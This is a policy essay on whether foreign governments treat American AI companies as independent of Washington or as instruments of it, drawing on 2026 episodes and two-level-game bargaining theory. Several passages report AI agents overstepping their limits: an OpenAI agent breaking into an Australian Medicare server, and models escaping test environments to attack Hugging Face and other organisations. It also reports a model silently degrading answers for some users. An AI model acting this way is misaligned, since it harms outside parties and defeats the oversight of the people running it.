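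The analysts offer three reasons for the attack, which may all be true. Iran may have wanted to cause economic harm by frightening investors away from Gulf states allied with the United States and by hurting technology companies that support the American stock market. It may have hoped to damage military computing or learn something about it. Or it may have wanted ordinary people in the Gulf to feel the effects of the war when their payments failed. Only the attempt to damage military computing requires Iran to have believed that Washington could use Amazon's power.

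Iran's published target lists suggest that a company's nationality mattered a good deal. After the March strikes, the Tasnim news agency published a list of the Revolutionary Guard's "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. By July Iran had designated 18 American technology companies, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). Alibaba and other Chinese firms also operate in the Gulf, and hitting a Chinese data centre would have unsettled investors too, but it would have made an enemy of Beijing.

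The Iran specialist Shaimaa Al-Mursi told The New Arab that she thinks Tehran wants to make the war expensive enough for Silicon Valley that the companies lobby Washington to keep their Gulf sites separate from military work. That plan treats the companies as having their own interests and some influence over their government, rather than as extensions of it. Iran may be publicly calling Amazon an arm of the American military while bombing it in the hope that fear will lead the company to press Washington for that separation.

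### What officials say and what they believe

Outsiders have to judge what Beijing or Tehran believes mostly from public statements, which are weak evidence. A post that appears just before a summit is a negotiating move, and almost any Chinese government would want to embarrass an American company that campaigns against China, whatever it believed about the company's independence. Suppose Chinese officials would have approved an essay like Yuyuan Tantian's 90 percent of the time if they saw Anthropic as an extension of the US government, and 80 percent of the time if they thought it was independent. Someone who began with even odds between these beliefs should then put the first at only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent.

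Censorship also affects what Chinese commentators have read. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* looked at how Chinese sources presented four Western essays in which rivalry between the United States and China was a central theme. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned the rivalry. Among sources presenting an essay in which Amodei wrote explicitly about the threat from China's government, 18 percent did. One translation replaced "CCP", for the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". Senior officials presumably have better translations, but readers of such versions may find Anthropic's hostility to Beijing hard to explain. If they don't comment on the subject, that is weak evidence of what they would think if they knew about it.

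The reported anxiety about Mythos is better evidence of what Chinese officials privately believe, because they apparently did not voice it in public. But it reached the press through unnamed people who may have had reasons to talk. For example, the Chinese government may have wanted to warn Washington without souring the mood before a summit. Military journals have a different bias. They are written more for fellow officers than for foreigners, but an officer who wants money for AI research has a reason to describe the American threat as large.

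A government's preparations are better evidence of its views than its words if they require some sacrifice. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Beijing had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic but was preparing sanctions and blacklists in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. Such a plan would punish American firms for what their government does. It would also require little sacrifice from Beijing, since Anthropic doesn't operate in China, and The Next Web calls it more a signal than a blow. If Chinese ministries were disconnecting important networks or replacing vulnerable software at great expense because of Mythos, that would be much better evidence of fear, although it still would not show whether they feared the company, the NSA or a thief who stole the model.

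Even Iran's drone attack on Amazon's data centres doesn't show whether Iran sees the firm's power as America's. Iran evidently thought the centres worth hitting, since the attack used up weapons and risked retaliation. But it could have attacked because the American military might be using the centres, or because Amazon's shareholders might complain to the president.

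## How do allies and other governments view American AI firms?

American allies know more about American AI firms than China or Iran does. British officials test some of the firms' models before release, Australian ministers meet their chief executives, and both governments can ask contacts in Washington about them. Allies also have more to lose from misjudging the firms, because their ministries and companies use American models. Four episodes in 2026 forced allied governments to decide whom to complain to, whom to court and what to stop relying on.

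### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. It refused to allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The dates that follow come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

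The United States had previously used such labels only for firms with Chinese or Russian owners, such as Huawei, according to *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House. Hegseth also seemed to threaten to stop the Pentagon's suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic. Since Amazon provides the company's cloud storage and Nvidia its chips, carrying out that threat might have destroyed Anthropic.

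OpenAI took over the Pentagon's business almost immediately. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause and negotiated some safeguards, although the contract is not public. The Pentagon could punish one supplier because it had another of similar quality. If one firm were far ahead, the Pentagon would not have that alternative.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the Pentagon had acted illegally under one of them by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the supply chain risk designation made under the other law, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further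 review.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The court did not find that Anthropic had done this. Still, the Pentagon's fear gives allied officials strong evidence that the American government does not regard Anthropic as its instrument.

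Anthropic's refusal to help spy on Americans was less reassuring to foreigners than to Americans. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Rosen, who runs Oxford University's technology policy programme, points out that neither company's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals. A foreign government could approve of the refusal and still have no promise that covers its own citizens.

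The dispute also gave allies a practical problem. Some members of NATO, and of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had built Claude into shared systems. Rosen thinks they may have to remove it on Washington's timetable and perhaps at their own expense. Britain's Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, another American company. The Pentagon had failed to make Anthropic accept its terms, but an order to American contractors could still change the software that British officers use.

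### Britain's offer

Britain saw the dispute as an opportunity to attract Anthropic. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials had drawn up proposals that included a larger London office and a dual listing, which would let investors trade the company's shares in London as well as in the United States. Anthropic has since expanded in London.

The officials seem to have treated Anthropic as separate from its own government, since they courted it while the two were fighting. They evidently thought the dispute had made the company more willing to accept an offer.

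But Britain had courted Anthropic before its quarrel with Washington, and it also courted companies on good terms with Washington. It signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services in February 2025 and a similar one with OpenAI that July. In September 2025 it welcomed a $30 billion investment from Microsoft during a state visit by President Trump. If Britain offers companies much the same things whether or not they quarrel with Washington, the offers are mostly ordinary competition for investment. The quarrel probably affected the timing of Britain's offers more than the policy behind them.

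Australia behaved similarly. *Albanese government reaches deal with $550b AI giant* reports that Amodei flew to Canberra to meet the treasurer and other ministers during Anthropic's legal battle with Trump. The government and Anthropic agreed to track how Australian industries adopt AI. But Australia refused to let Anthropic or OpenAI bypass its copyright law when training models.

A government that really saw the company as separate from the US government, and wanted to benefit from that, would ask for something Washington could not take away. For Britain, this might be a complete copy of the model on computers in Britain, with British staff able to run it. A London office gives Britain jobs, tax revenue and a few hundred people the government can talk to, and a London listing lets British investors buy shares. Neither would keep Claude running in British hospitals if an American official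 ordered Anthropic to stop providing it.

### The June export controls

On 12 June, two months after the reports of Britain's offer, an order from the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's two strongest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, until 1 July.

Taken literally, a ban on foreign nationals would include a British engineer in Anthropic's own London office.

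The order came just before the G7 summit in Évian, France, where leaders discussed whether Washington could switch off AI that their countries depended on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* says Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned the others that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Although Anthropic had turned the models off, Carney's warning was about the American government. His warning reflects a limited form of the extension view, since it concerns Washington's power to stop a company rather than to command one.

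Even before the order, some Europeans worried that the American government could use American technology firms to cut off services or obtain data. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in The Hague, lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's consent. The executive said he could not, but that it had never happened.

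The American government had a serious case for the June order. Mythos had shown that AI could quickly find and exploit software flaws, and Washington wanted American companies and agencies to fix as many as possible before rivals had similar tools. Two reports then suggested this plan was failing. Unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users could sometimes get around the safeguards on public ones. If officials believed that a model could help break into power grids and that the company could not tell who was using it, a sudden halt was a reasonable precaution. It lasted 19 days. Allies would also have suffered if criminals had used the models to attack software everyone runs.

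The administration also had a reason not to do this often. At an AI summit in Delhi in February, its delegation had urged other countries to buy what it called the American AI stack, meaning American chips, models and applications. Countries are less likely to buy it if they expect to lose access without warning.

Matthew Ferren, who used to plan cyber strategy at the Pentagon, makes this objection in the Council on Foreign Relations article. He accepts restrictions on China but argues that defenders benefit most when many of them have the best tools, even if some attackers get them too. He wants Washington to make such decisions openly, consistently, and in coordination with allies. Coordination would make Washington's power to cut off an ally more predictable, but Washington would still have that power.

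Ferren also describes an earlier problem that didn't involve the American government. Fable 5 had been silently giving worse answers to users whom Anthropic suspected of trying to copy its technology, and the company apologised on 11 June, just before the order. A foreign ministry that noticed its answers getting worse that week could not easily have told whether the cause was Anthropic, the American government or a fault in its own software.

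### The breach in Australia

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI researchers had asked the agent, an internal model, to look into public spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics server, where it read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which relies on emails and texts that the government gave parliament.

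These documents show that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company told Australia 29 days later, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. Australian officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, so his government was responsible for about two of the fourteen weeks before the public was told.

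Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI for the breach of an Australian health department website. In his *Press conference* (2026), he said he had expressed "extreme concern" to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the company had taken far too long to report the breach. A journalist asked whether a state might be behind it, but the government described the breach as an accident that no foreign state had ordered. Albanese assumed that the research had a commercial purpose, and his deputy, Richard Marles, stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

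After the OpenAI agent breach, Australia publicly demanded faster notification and a technical explanation from the company, and it considered a police investigation. No request to Washington to restrain OpenAI has become public. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Marles thought the breach mainly showed that Australia needed close ties with the leading AI developers. A government review also recommended working more closely with other countries.

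On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. The government plans to pass a law in 2027 requiring AI companies to build security into their models, let outside experts test them, publish safety plans and quickly report serious incidents. The rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to AP's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026), so a Chinese company would have to meet the same standards as OpenAI.

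The Australian government is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would be guilty if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia could enforce this duty through its police and courts, and by closing its market to the company. It chose this approach over arguing that the United States had neglected its own duty under international law to try to prevent such harm.

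Australia's treatment of a Chinese company shows how much nationality matters. In February 2025 it banned DeepSeek's products from government devices as a security risk, although no DeepSeek agent was known to have broken into anything. After OpenAI's agent did break in, the government promised regulation and closer cooperation. Perhaps Australian officials believe that an American company is freer than a Chinese one to refuse its government. They may also worry less about what the American government would do with their data. If so, they could treat the breach as a matter for a regulator even if they think Washington controls OpenAI.

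Regulating OpenAI could still bring Australia into conflict with Washington. The Trump administration was already angry about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its plans to make platforms pay for news, and had called some Australian online safety proposals censorship. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) largely agreed on this risk. One thought Australian politicians either did not expect a backlash or had decided that voters' fear of AI mattered more. If the United States retaliated to protect OpenAI, Australia would then have a dispute with the US government.

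### Europe's inquiries

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has also put questions to companies about accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the European Commission documents, but its AI Office judged them insufficient. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had sent both companies formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models' use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

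On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

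It may not have the power to do so here. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If lawyers reject that argument, Europe could regulate a model on sale in Europe but not the same model during testing in California, even if it breaks into a European computer. Its other legal options would be ordinary hacking laws, which usually require intent, or a complaint to the American government.

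The Commission's inquiries are weak evidence of what it believes about the companies' independence. A market regulator writes to companies because the laws it enforces apply to them. The Commission has fined Google and Apple billions of euros without having to decide whether the US government controlled them.

American retaliation could also turn a European fine into a dispute between governments. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. That December his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped write the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States. The Commission can hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did, but it has to consider how the American president might react.

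### Accidents and access

In these episodes, foreign governments held companies responsible for accidents, but worried about the American government when they feared losing access. These positions are consistent if governments see a firm as separate from its home government on safety and as a limited extension of it on supply.

The pattern might only reflect who acted in each case. Allies complained about Washington because an American department issued the June order, and Australia complained to OpenAI because an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. Any sensible government would have done the same, whatever it believed about the relationship between Washington and American AI firms. A better test would be an incident with an unclear cause, such as a model that stopped working in one country during a trade dispute while the company blamed a technical fault. If that country's government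 called the White House first, that would show who it believed controlled the company.

Diplomacy could produce the same pattern. Australia depends on the United States for its defence and is buying American nuclear-powered submarines. So a minister who privately blamed American officials for letting OpenAI test an agent so carelessly would have good reason to criticise Altman in public instead.

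Governments have also feared that companies themselves would cut off access. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week to resist a law that would make it pay publishers. The block also affected the pages of health departments and emergency services. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, began blocking news in Canada for a similar reason. Albanese and Carney both lead countries where an American company has cut off access on its own initiative.

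A government's purchases may be a better guide to whom it fears. Suppose B's hospitals use one American model, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that the company cuts them off. If they add a second American supplier with the same risk, and the two companies decide independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25 percent. But if the danger is that Washington orders all American companies to stop, adding a second American supplier leaves the chance at 5 percent. A government that fears companies should therefore buy from several of them, while one that fears Washington needs a supplier outside the United States or a model it can run itself.

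Some allies have been making deals with their own AI companies. In 2025 Canada signed an agreement with the Toronto company Cohere to use its AI in government, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a similar arrangement with Mistral, a company in Paris. These deals could reflect a fear of Washington, but both predate the June order, and governments also like to support local companies because they provide jobs.

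The June order covered two Anthropic models, so foreign users could switch to another American supplier, such as OpenAI or Google. They had less reason to count on this afterwards, because OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the US government's request, according to Lawfare.

Surveys give only indirect evidence of what foreign publics think of American AI firms. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Low trust in the United States could mean that respondents think Washington is too weak to control its companies, or that it uses them for its own purposes. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether an American AI company would refuse a US government order to cut off foreign customers or hand over their data.

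### India, the Gulf and Japan

The United Arab Emirates seems to share the allies' belief that Washington controls access, but it has responded by moving closer to the United States. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI, G42 and several American companies would build a data centre. The project needed American permission to export the chips.

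The Emirati government bargained with Trump and the companies together, as though it needed both and expected them to cooperate. This is close to the extension view, but without the usual rivalry. A small, rich country that cannot match American AI may decide that being useful to Washington is the best way to keep access to it. This strategy also made the Emirates a more attractive target for Iran, which bombed two of Amazon's data centres there in March 2026.

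Japan fits the pattern on accidents less well. Its AI law, passed in May 2025, relies on guidance and voluntary cooperation and imposes no fines. That October, its AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with Anthropic to work together on evaluating models. Japan may be less inclined than Australia to punish companies, but when it wrote the law, it had not discovered an American AI agent in its health ministry's computers. Australia was also friendlier to OpenAI before September 2026.

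India has welcomed American companies while trying to reduce its dependence on them. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion plan for data centres and other AI infrastructure in the state of Andhra Pradesh. In April 2025 the Indian government had chosen Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a model that India could run without any foreign company's permission. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also attended the G7 summit as a guest while leaders were discussing America's ability to cut off access to its AI.

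In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office computers. The ministry treated both as a danger to confidential documents, whereas Australia banned only DeepSeek. The danger did not depend on whether Washington controlled OpenAI or Beijing controlled DeepSeek, because entering documents into either tool would send them outside the ministry.

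## Can foreign governments help a host state restrain its own firm?

None of the allied governments in the disputes of 2026 publicly offered to help Washington control an American AI company. A foreign government that wanted to help a host state could put the same limits on its own companies, share evidence of what the host state's company had done on its territory, refuse to let the company relocate there if it tried to leave the host state, or send inspectors to work with the host state's.

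### Four ways to help

A's president may want to slow the company down but fear that B's companies will catch up. If B puts matching limits on its own companies, the president has less to fear, and the company loses one of its best arguments against A's limits.

Much depends on the kind of limit. Suppose B's best model is seven months behind, the average Chinese lag in Epoch AI's figures. If both governments forbid anything stronger than the company's current model, the company has to stop at once, while B's companies can carry on for seven months. B's promise doesn't constrain it until then, so A can't yet tell whether B will keep it. If both governments instead freeze all development today, B's companies stay seven months behind for as long as the freeze lasts. Naval powers had a similar problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five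 that Britain or the United States had. Japan accepted the ratio but came to resent it, and in 1934 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Either government could cheat by moving its best researchers into a secret military project, but detecting this early would make restraint less risky. In the earlier example, A restrained its company only if it thought B was at least 43 percent likely to help. If A could catch B racing soon enough to cut its own loss from 8 points to 6, a 20 percent chance would be enough.

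Barnett and Scher would start with an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional ability to halt dangerous AI development on demand. Governments would have to monitor large collections of chips and guard model files against theft. Countries that disagree about whether to halt could still build the switch together, so it is an easier first request than a halt. Barnett and Scher accept that the switch would be hard to build and that using it would delay AI's benefits.

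Sharing evidence requires less of both sides. A's regulators mostly see what the company shows them, whereas B has network logs of what the company's AI did in B. Volkswagen is a useful precedent because Germany had strong reasons to protect the company, in which the German state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the votes. American researchers and regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. After the US government announced this in September 2015, German authorities ordered a recall of 2.4 million cars, and in 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion. The United States also imposed much larger penalties, so it is hard to say how much the evidence achieved by itself.

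If a foreign government shares logs showing how the firm's agent got into a ministry, the host state learns how to get in too. The foreign government can fix the flaw before sharing the logs, but the host state will still learn what the foreign government can detect. The foreign government could also cheat by leaving out entries that embarrass it, or by forging entries to hurt a competitor of its own companies. The host state could pass the logs to its spies, or to the firm, which would then know how to avoid detection next time.

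Other governments make A's threat to cut the company's electricity more credible if they refuse to take the company in. The files that hold a large model fit on a few hard drives, so A can't count on keeping them in the country. But training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to smuggle. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of these chips, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few governments could therefore stop a runaway company from buying new chips. Keeping it out of existing data centres would take many more governments, since any country that already has enough chips could host it.

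Governments have tried something comparable with tax havens. In 2021 more than 130 of them agreed that large companies should pay at least 15 percent tax. If one country charged less, others could collect the difference, so a haven would gain little by staying out. A similar rule for AI might shut a company's products out of every participating market if the company moved to a country that had not joined. But such a rule can fail. In June 2025 the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the tax agreement's main enforcement rules after Washington threatened a retaliatory tax.

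B would lose investment by turning the company away, and it could cheat by quietly renting computers to a subsidiary with a different name. A could also cheat by asking other countries to refuse the company while letting it expand in a friendly one. The worst mistake B's prime minister could make would be to misjudge why the company was leaving A. Its engineers might have fled to avoid carrying out an order from A's president to attack B's power grid, and by turning them away she would send them back to him.

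Joint inspection gives A more specialists and a witness. If A announces that it has switched the system off, other countries have more reason to believe it when B's inspectors confirm it. That confirmation also makes misplaced help less harmful to B, as in the earlier example. British and American institutes have already jointly tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. But inspectors can study a closed model only if the company gives them access or A forces it to.

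Suppose the company has declared 20 data centres and is secretly training a forbidden model in one of them. If inspectors visit five at random each month and would recognise the training on sight, they have a 25 percent chance of finding it in the first month and an 82 percent chance of finding it within six months. If the company is using an undeclared 21st data centre instead, the inspectors have no chance of finding the training, and their clean reports will make B less careful. A also takes a risk, because inspectors can steal secrets. In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

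Sharing evidence is probably B's best first step. The prime minister can hand over the logs of a single incident, see what A does with them, and stop if A misuses them.

### The game at home

A's president still has to get any such deal accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes leaders in this position as playing two games at once. They bargain with foreign leaders, and they also bargain with the domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups whose approval the deal needs, whether or not there is a formal vote. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win this approval the leader's win-set. Two countries can agree only on a deal that is in both leaders' win-sets.

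Putnam's main example is the Bonn summit of 1978. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised faster growth, and the United States promised to let its oil price rise to the world level. Putnam concluded that each government did something it would not have done without the negotiations, but that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other governments were demanding. Foreign pressure helped these minorities win arguments they had been losing.

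Putnam distinguishes between a leader who breaks a promise deliberately and one who can't get it carried out at home, and calls the second case involuntary defection. If A's president promises to slow the company and the company ignores him, he has defected involuntarily, but to B this may look exactly like bad faith.

Under the theory, the president also has a reason to appear weak. Negotiators with a small win-set can often get better terms, because they can truthfully say that nobody at home will accept less. A president who fully controls the company could gain by pretending that he doesn't, then asking B for concessions in return for a restraint he could have ordered on his own. The prime minister should be a little suspicious if the host complains about its company only when it wants something.

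### American pressure on Japan

In 1989 and 1990, in talks known as the Structural Impediments Initiative, the United States pressed Japan to change five features of its economy that Washington thought kept American goods out. The Japanese call such foreign pressure *gaiatsu*. Schoppa (1993), in *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes*, used the talks to find out when it works. The same two countries were bargaining over all five issues at the same time, so differences in their overall power can't explain why the results varied.

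| Issue | American demand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public works | Much higher spending | Japan promised 430 trillion yen over ten years |
| Large shops | An end to rules that let small shopkeepers block them | Japan cut an approval process that could take ten years to about one |
| Land | Taxes that would encourage owners to sell or build | Some changes, weaker than Washington wanted |
| Cartels and bid-rigging | Tougher enforcement | Higher penalties, but limited change in practice |
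| *Keiretsu*, groups of companies that own shares in and buy from one another | Looser ties | Little change |

Washington did best where many Japanese already agreed with it. Consumers and retail chains wanted large shops, but small shopkeepers had dominated the decisions. The talks made the issue national news and brought in people whom the shopkeepers had been able to ignore. Schoppa calls this strategy participation expansion. He argues that it is most likely to work when a small group has been making the decision and the foreign demand has untapped support outside it.

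On public works, American negotiators offered a solution to a problem that the Japanese already recognised, a tactic Schoppa calls alternative specification. Japan was rich but had poor sewers, parks and roads, and many politicians in the ruling party liked building things. Only the finance ministry strongly objected. The tactic works best when foreigners can attach their proposal to an accepted domestic problem. By contrast, few Japanese outside government were complaining about the *keiretsu*, and big business defended them.

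Five issues in one negotiation are a small sample, and a reform's secret supporters are easier to identify after it has passed. Japan also depended on the United States for its defence and much of its trade. If American pressure failed on the *keiretsu* despite that dependence, B shouldn't expect much from pressure alone.

### Who would want the help in America?

Schoppa's conditions for participation expansion seem to hold in the United States. Much American policy on the strongest AI models has come from executive orders and Commerce Department decisions, without a vote in Congress. Limits also have support beyond the officials who make these decisions. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety even if that meant slower development. When the House of Representatives voted that year for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, 40 state attorneys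 general from both parties objected, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

State officials could use evidence from abroad. If Australia gave California its logs of the Medicare breach, Californian legislators would have a documented case to cite. Foreign governments could also tie their requests to American problems, as American negotiators did with Japanese sewers. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into, is based in New York. Requiring companies to report such incidents within days would protect American businesses as well as Australian ministries.

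The minorities Putnam described were inside their governments. The closest equivalent in Washington may be the officials behind the June order against Anthropic's two strongest models, who were worried about dangerous capabilities and willing to hurt an American company. Allies might have done better to support a temporary halt in return for a role in the testing than to complain about losing access.

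Some AI companies could also be allies. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a global slowdown, although leading companies may gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, takes Anthropic's warnings seriously but doesn't want governments to use them as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

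Whether a foreign government's request helped would depend on which country made it. Knopf, in *Beyond two-level games*, criticises Putnam's approach for neglecting third parties such as military allies, which he considers important in the American-Soviet negotiations over medium-range nuclear missiles. An American senator who wants inspections can quote the Australian prime minister without much risk, but if she quotes Xi Jinping, her opponents will tell voters. China may therefore help American supporters of restraint more by limiting its own companies than by praising those supporters.

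### How a company becomes a national cause

Foreign pressure can also unite a country behind a company that many of its people dislike. Schoppa (1999) draws on laboratory studies in which people accepted some threats as a normal part of bargaining but saw others as illegitimate. Illegitimate threats can cause a backlash that leaves the threatening side with less.

The Clinton administration's trade talks with Japan fit this finding. The administration wanted measurable increases in Japanese purchases of American cars and parts, and in May 1995 it threatened 100 percent tariffs on Japanese luxury cars. Japanese consumers had little to gain from such targets, and their government could present its refusal as a defence of free trade. The June settlement included no official promise to meet numerical targets. Schoppa's *Bargaining with Japan* (1997) tries to explain why neither the Bush nor the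 Clinton administration could compel Japan to end anti-competitive practices.

Foreign pressure led the Chinese government to protect ByteDance, a Chinese company it had recently punished. In 2018 Chinese regulators closed one of ByteDance's most popular apps for vulgar content, and the company's founder published a humiliating apology. Two years later President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. Within weeks China extended its export controls to cover algorithms that recommend content, so ByteDance needed Beijing's permission to sell them. The Chinese government did not become gentler with ByteDance at home, but it could not let a foreign president take the company's technology. Huawei's troubles abroad also led the government to defend that company.

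The prime minister could lower this risk by asking A for a rule that applies to every company and also protects people in A. If the prime minister instead demanded that A punish one famous company, or share its technology with B, the company could much more easily portray the demand as an attack on the nation.

### Rivalry as an argument against rules

Companies can make that argument even if no foreign government has threatened them. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google, replying to the same request for ideas about national AI policy, wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) cites both letters as evidence of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win the AI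 race. Politicians hold this belief too. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doesn't dispute that AI affects national security, but he argues that the sacrifice depends on three false assumptions.

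One claim is that moving faster produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. This is weaker evidence than it was in 2025, because the best Chinese model was 12 points behind on the harder Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. If AI starts to speed up its own development, even a lead of a few months could also be decisive.

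Another assumption is that rules slow innovation. Abiri cites a review that found environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness, and notes that most research on the subject concerns the environment. This is reasonable evidence against assuming the worst about AI rules. But he goes too far in crediting environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, since both also received generous subsidies.

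Abiri also disputes the last assumption, that going faster without rules makes a country safer. He argues that unregulated development spreads tools for propaganda and cyberattacks in the near term, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually leads countries to deploy AI they can't control. If each country drops its rules because the other might, both become less safe. The companies benefit in the meantime, which he thinks helps explain why people still believe the assumption.

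People who think the race is real can make a serious case that restraint today uses up the time that safety will need later. Barnett and Scher describe a plan for a US National Project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then controls its development worldwide. They base it on scenarios by Amodei and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous stage, whereas a close race would force it to hurry.

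History gives them some support. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but had no system of inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

Barnett and Scher think the National Project would reduce misuse of AI, because fewer people would have the strongest models. But they rate the risks of war and losing control of AI as high. They also list many things the project would have to do, such as staying ahead, avoiding provoking an attack, noticing if its own methods were becoming too dangerous, and resisting any attempt by its leaders to seize power.

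The National Project is very different from the deregulation that Abiri attacks, because the government would restrain private companies far more than any regulator does now. Its supporters would oppose matching limits if they expected B to cheat, but they might welcome B's evidence about the company and would certainly want B to deny the company refuge. Someone who believes in the race can therefore still accept some kinds of foreign help.

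### What diplomacy has produced

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

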